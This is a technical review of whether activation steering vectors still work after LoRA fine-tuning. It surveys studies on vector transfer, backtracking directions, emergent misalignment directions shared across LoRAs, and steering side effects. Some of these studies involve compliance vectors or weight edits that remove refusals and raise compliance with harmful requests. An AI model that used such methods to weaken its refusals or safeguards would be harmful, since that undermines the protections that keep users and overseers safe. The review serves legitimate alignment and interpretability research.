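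*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether steering vectors transfer to a LoRA-tuned model. Its method, BiPO, trains a vector on pairs of complete answers, the first showing a behaviour and the second its opposite. Each training step randomly adds or subtracts the vector. Adding it should make the first answer more likely relative to the second, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

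Cao and colleagues trained the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and added them, unchanged, to Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat and Vicuna 7B. The first is the same chat model with a LoRA trained on Chinese instructions. Other developers had fine-tuned Vicuna from Llama 2 on conversations shared by users, and the paper doesn't specify whether that training was full or low-rank. The vectors for traits such as power-seeking worked on both models, even though the training pairs were in English and the Chinese model's test questions were in Chinese.

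Cao and colleagues describe the transfer as strong but show the scores only in a chart. The LoRA test was also fairly easy. Training a LoRA on Chinese instructions is unlikely to change how the model handles power-seeking, so Av may well have been small. A LoRA trained on business negotiations would be a harder test.

Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one per layer in each model, then moved the vectors between models of the same family. In the table, 0 is the recipient's score without vectors and 1 is its score with vectors trained on the recipient.

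| Vectors from → used on | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors trained on a base model keep between 55% and 94% of their benefit when applied to the instruction-tuned version, which is the direction of transfer developers usually need. They keep only about a third on the models specialised for mathematics. In one of the 14 cases, the transferred vectors made the receiving model perform worse than it did without any. The receiving models are checkpoints published by their developers, and Sinii and colleagues don't describe any of them as LoRA-tuned.

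A high relative score can also reflect a small gain. If a model's own vectors improve it by only two points, a relative score of 0.94 is a gain of less than two points. Part of what transfers may not be reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly makes the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt recovers about 75% of the vector's benefit. This effect could easily carry over to a related model, or be useless in one that already starts its answers that way.

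### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

A vector can also have a strong effect on the fine-tuned model but no visible effect on the original. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. The vector affects backtracking, in which the model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait".

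Ward and colleagues collected 300 reasoning traces from the fine-tuned model and marked where it backtracked. They then ran both models on these traces and recorded the activations at layer 10. Each model's vector is its average activation 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking minus its average over the full traces. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack to a similar extent, but neither made the base model backtrack. The direction therefore exists before fine-tuning, but it triggers backtracking only in the fine-tuned model. The vectors don't simply promote words like "Wait", since multiplying the base model's vector by the matrix that scores tokens doesn't favour those words.

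This is a strong interaction between a weight change and a vector, so testing a vector on the original model can miss an effect that appears only after fine-tuning. However, Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they might have missed cases where the base model changed course in other words. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, although the vector had a larger effect. They tested a single model and don't specify whether its fine-tuning was full or low-rank.

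They also found the direction active throughout the text, including where the model did not backtrack. They concluded that it is probably one of several signals behind the behaviour. Removing it might therefore not stop backtracking.

### Misalignment directions shared by several LoRAs

A developer with many LoRAs would prefer one vector that corrects the same fault in all of them. Emergent misalignment is a natural test because different kinds of narrow training produce similar bad behaviour. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, and that directions taken from one model can suppress misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir then ask whether the models also share the components that produce the behaviour.

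Haseeb and Tahir trained three rank-32 LoRAs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 prompts from other fields, the adapted models gave coherent but misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. For each model, Haseeb and Tahir computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.

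Adding each model's own vector at layer 23 increased misalignment further. The number of misaligned answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20 for the medical LoRA, from 7 to 10 out of 20 for finance, and from 30 to 48 out of 80 for sports. Only the sports increase is clearly larger than chance would produce. Haseeb and Tahir used this step to check the directions and did not subtract them or move them between models.

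They then looked for attention heads that push activations along these directions. For each of the 368 heads below layer 23, they copied the head's output from the adapted model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 moved towards misalignment. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five for all three LoRAs.

To test whether the heads matter, they replaced the outputs of each adapted model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model while the adapted model wrote its answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The random heads came from the same layers as the top five.

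| LoRA | No change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. Replacing a few heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in two models and two fifths in the third. The method takes more compute than steering because the original model has to run alongside the adapted one to supply the replacement outputs.

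Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the adapted models. They measured the effect as the model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. On average, an output from another model restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own output, so the heads function similarly in all three models.

This is encouraging for a shared correction, but the three LoRAs share a starting model, rank and learning rate, and all learned to give harmful advice. The answers used to compute the three vectors came from the medical model alone, and the replacement and exchange tests used only nine prompts.

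Whether a LoRA moves activations along a shared direction may also depend on its rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, LoRAs trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned at rank 1, but the effect fell almost to zero as the rank rose to 64, and the movement along the misalignment direction shrank too. One interpretation in the paper is that a low-rank LoRA reuses an existing direction because it has few available, while a higher-rank LoRA can learn the narrow task separately. If so, the same vector might correct a low-rank LoRA but have little to correct in a higher-rank one.

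The pattern isn't general. The 7B and 14B models gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank, while a 3B model with Haseeb and Tahir's rank-32 LoRAs did so far more often. The training data were different, and the effects of training on harmful advice may spread to other subjects more readily than those of training on insecure code.

### Side effects after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may alter a steering vector's side effects even if the vector still changes the intended behaviour. Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models (*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*). Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

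Raedler and colleagues warn that a single overall score can hide this difference. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes the activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary mostly along a few directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share those directions, so a vector could hardly affect one without affecting the others. Another hypothesis, based on the cross term, is that the changed weights redirect the vector towards other behaviours. Recomputing the vector on the fine-tuned model would help to distinguish the two, since a new vector might avoid the redirection but not the shared directions. The abstract of their 2025 workshop paper doesn't name the models or the tuning method, so it isn't evidence about LoRA in particular.

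Side effects also occur without fine-tuning. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could change a second even if steering towards the second did not change the first. Side effects in an adapted model therefore need to be compared with those in the original model. Otherwise, a developer may blame the LoRA for a problem that the steering vector also causes in the original model.

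Ong and colleagues could predict much about the side effects of steering in advance. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, and they could predict its direction from the unsteered model's activations. A LoRA changes those activations, so predictions made for the original model may not hold after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also make a model easier to steer, even when it teaches the model to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained LoRAs that enable models to report when someone is steering them. They then steered the original and adapted versions of five models towards a specific wrong answer on each of 150 factual questions, computing the vectors separately for each version. Steering succeeded more often in the adapted version of every model, with increases from 4.3 percentage points in Qwen2.5 7B to 25.4 in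 Gemma 2 9B.

Part of this increase comes from the adapted models writing more coherently. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen2.5 32B were incoherent, while the adapted models remained fluent. These LoRAs were trained with steered activations, so an ordinary LoRA might not have this effect.

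A second test used harmful requests and a compliance vector. Without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1% of requests and its adapted version with 23%, so the LoRA had already weakened refusals. With steering, the gap between the two models was 32 to 36 percentage points at every strength. Subtracting the initial gap of about 22 points leaves 10 to 14 points for the interaction between the LoRA and the vector.

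### Recomputing the vector

The safest approach is to recompute the vector on the adapted model. For a difference-of-means vector, this takes only a few minutes, because it only requires running the same pairs of texts with the LoRA switched on. Trained vectors take more work to replace. Updating those of Sinii and colleagues would require another round of reinforcement learning, so a developer might reasonably try the old ones first.

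In the backtracking experiment, the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own, so recomputing the vector isn't always necessary. Recomputing can also be insufficient, because a difference of means shows how the adapted model represents a trait but not how its later layers will respond to a shift in that direction. The cross term remains with the new vector. Training the vector with the LoRA switched on would account for that response, because the training loss depends on the model's final output.

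The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is a quick first check, but it can't replace a behavioural test. The two backtracking vectors had a similarity of 0.74 and affected any given model in similar ways, but the effect of either vector differed greatly between the two models.

Experiments with steering vectors stored in the weights also support retesting after fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to remove refusals or to shorten answers, and then trained them further on ordinary data. The edit that removed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The effect shrank more when training put more pressure on the model to reverse the steered behaviour,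 and that pressure depends on both the data and the training method.

Training reversed only 0.4% of the edit, so the models had recovered their old behaviour in some other way. Checking that a stored vector is still in the weights therefore does not show that it still works. The same could happen to a vector applied at generation time. If the LoRA learns to refuse in a different way, a vector that suppresses refusal may lose its effect even though the vector has not changed.

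### Choosing the two strengths

The cross term is proportional to αs, so the best steering strength depends on the strength of the LoRA. In the first example, the LoRA doubled the vector's effect, so a developer would have to halve α to get the original shift. A steering strength chosen on the original model could therefore be too high for an adapted model, beyond the peak of its dose-response curve.

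To tune the two together, a developer can try a small grid, such as three LoRA strengths and five steering strengths. Each of the 15 combinations needs a score for the LoRA's task, a score for the steered trait and some measure of unrelated behaviour. Including zero for both strengths also gives the comparison used in the table of Panickssery and colleagues' results:

interaction = both − LoRA only − vector only + neither

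A value near zero means the effects are additive. A large positive or negative value is a reason to recompute the steering vector or choose another layer.

The LoRA's strength deserves as much attention as the vector's. Fonseca Rivera and Africa scaled their LoRA for Gemma 2 9B and measured how often the adapted model detected steering and how well it scored on general tests.

| LoRA strength | GSM8K | MMLU | Steering detected |
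|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 73.9% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78.1% | 70.9% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 66.5% | 67.0% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 33.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 13.0% | 51.1% | 95% |

Reducing the LoRA's strength from 1.0 to 0.9 preserved the trained skill and recovered 20 points on GSM8K. This LoRA damaged the model unusually badly, so weakening most other LoRAs would recover less. But if steering an adapted model lowers its general scores, weakening the LoRA slightly may help more than weakening the vector. For example, subtracting a persona vector after fine-tuning can lower MMLU scores, and weakening the LoRA might recover part of that loss.

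### Serving a LoRA and a vector together

The simplest approach is to merge one LoRA into the model's weights and choose a steering vector for each request. If requests need different LoRAs, the server has to keep the LoRAs separate from the model's weights. A rank-8 LoRA on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama 3 8B then adds about 0.26% to the multiplications per token. The percentage increase in delay may differ, because it depends on how well the server's software handles many small calculations.

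Steering also affects which requests can share a key-value cache. A server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and it may reuse those of a shared prompt for several requests. Steering the prompt tokens changes their keys and values in all later layers, so steered and unsteered requests can't share them. Steering only after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but requests with different LoRAs still generally can't share a cache.

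With separate LoRAs, the server also has to match each vector to the right LoRA. Ten LoRAs and ten traits make 100 combinations. If each combination needs its own single-layer vector, the vectors take up less than a megabyte for Llama 3 8B, and computing them at five minutes each would take about eight hours on one GPU. Testing is more work, since trying 15 strengths for every combination would require 1,500 evaluations. A developer might first measure the interaction at one setting for each combination, then test all 15 strengths only where the interaction is large.
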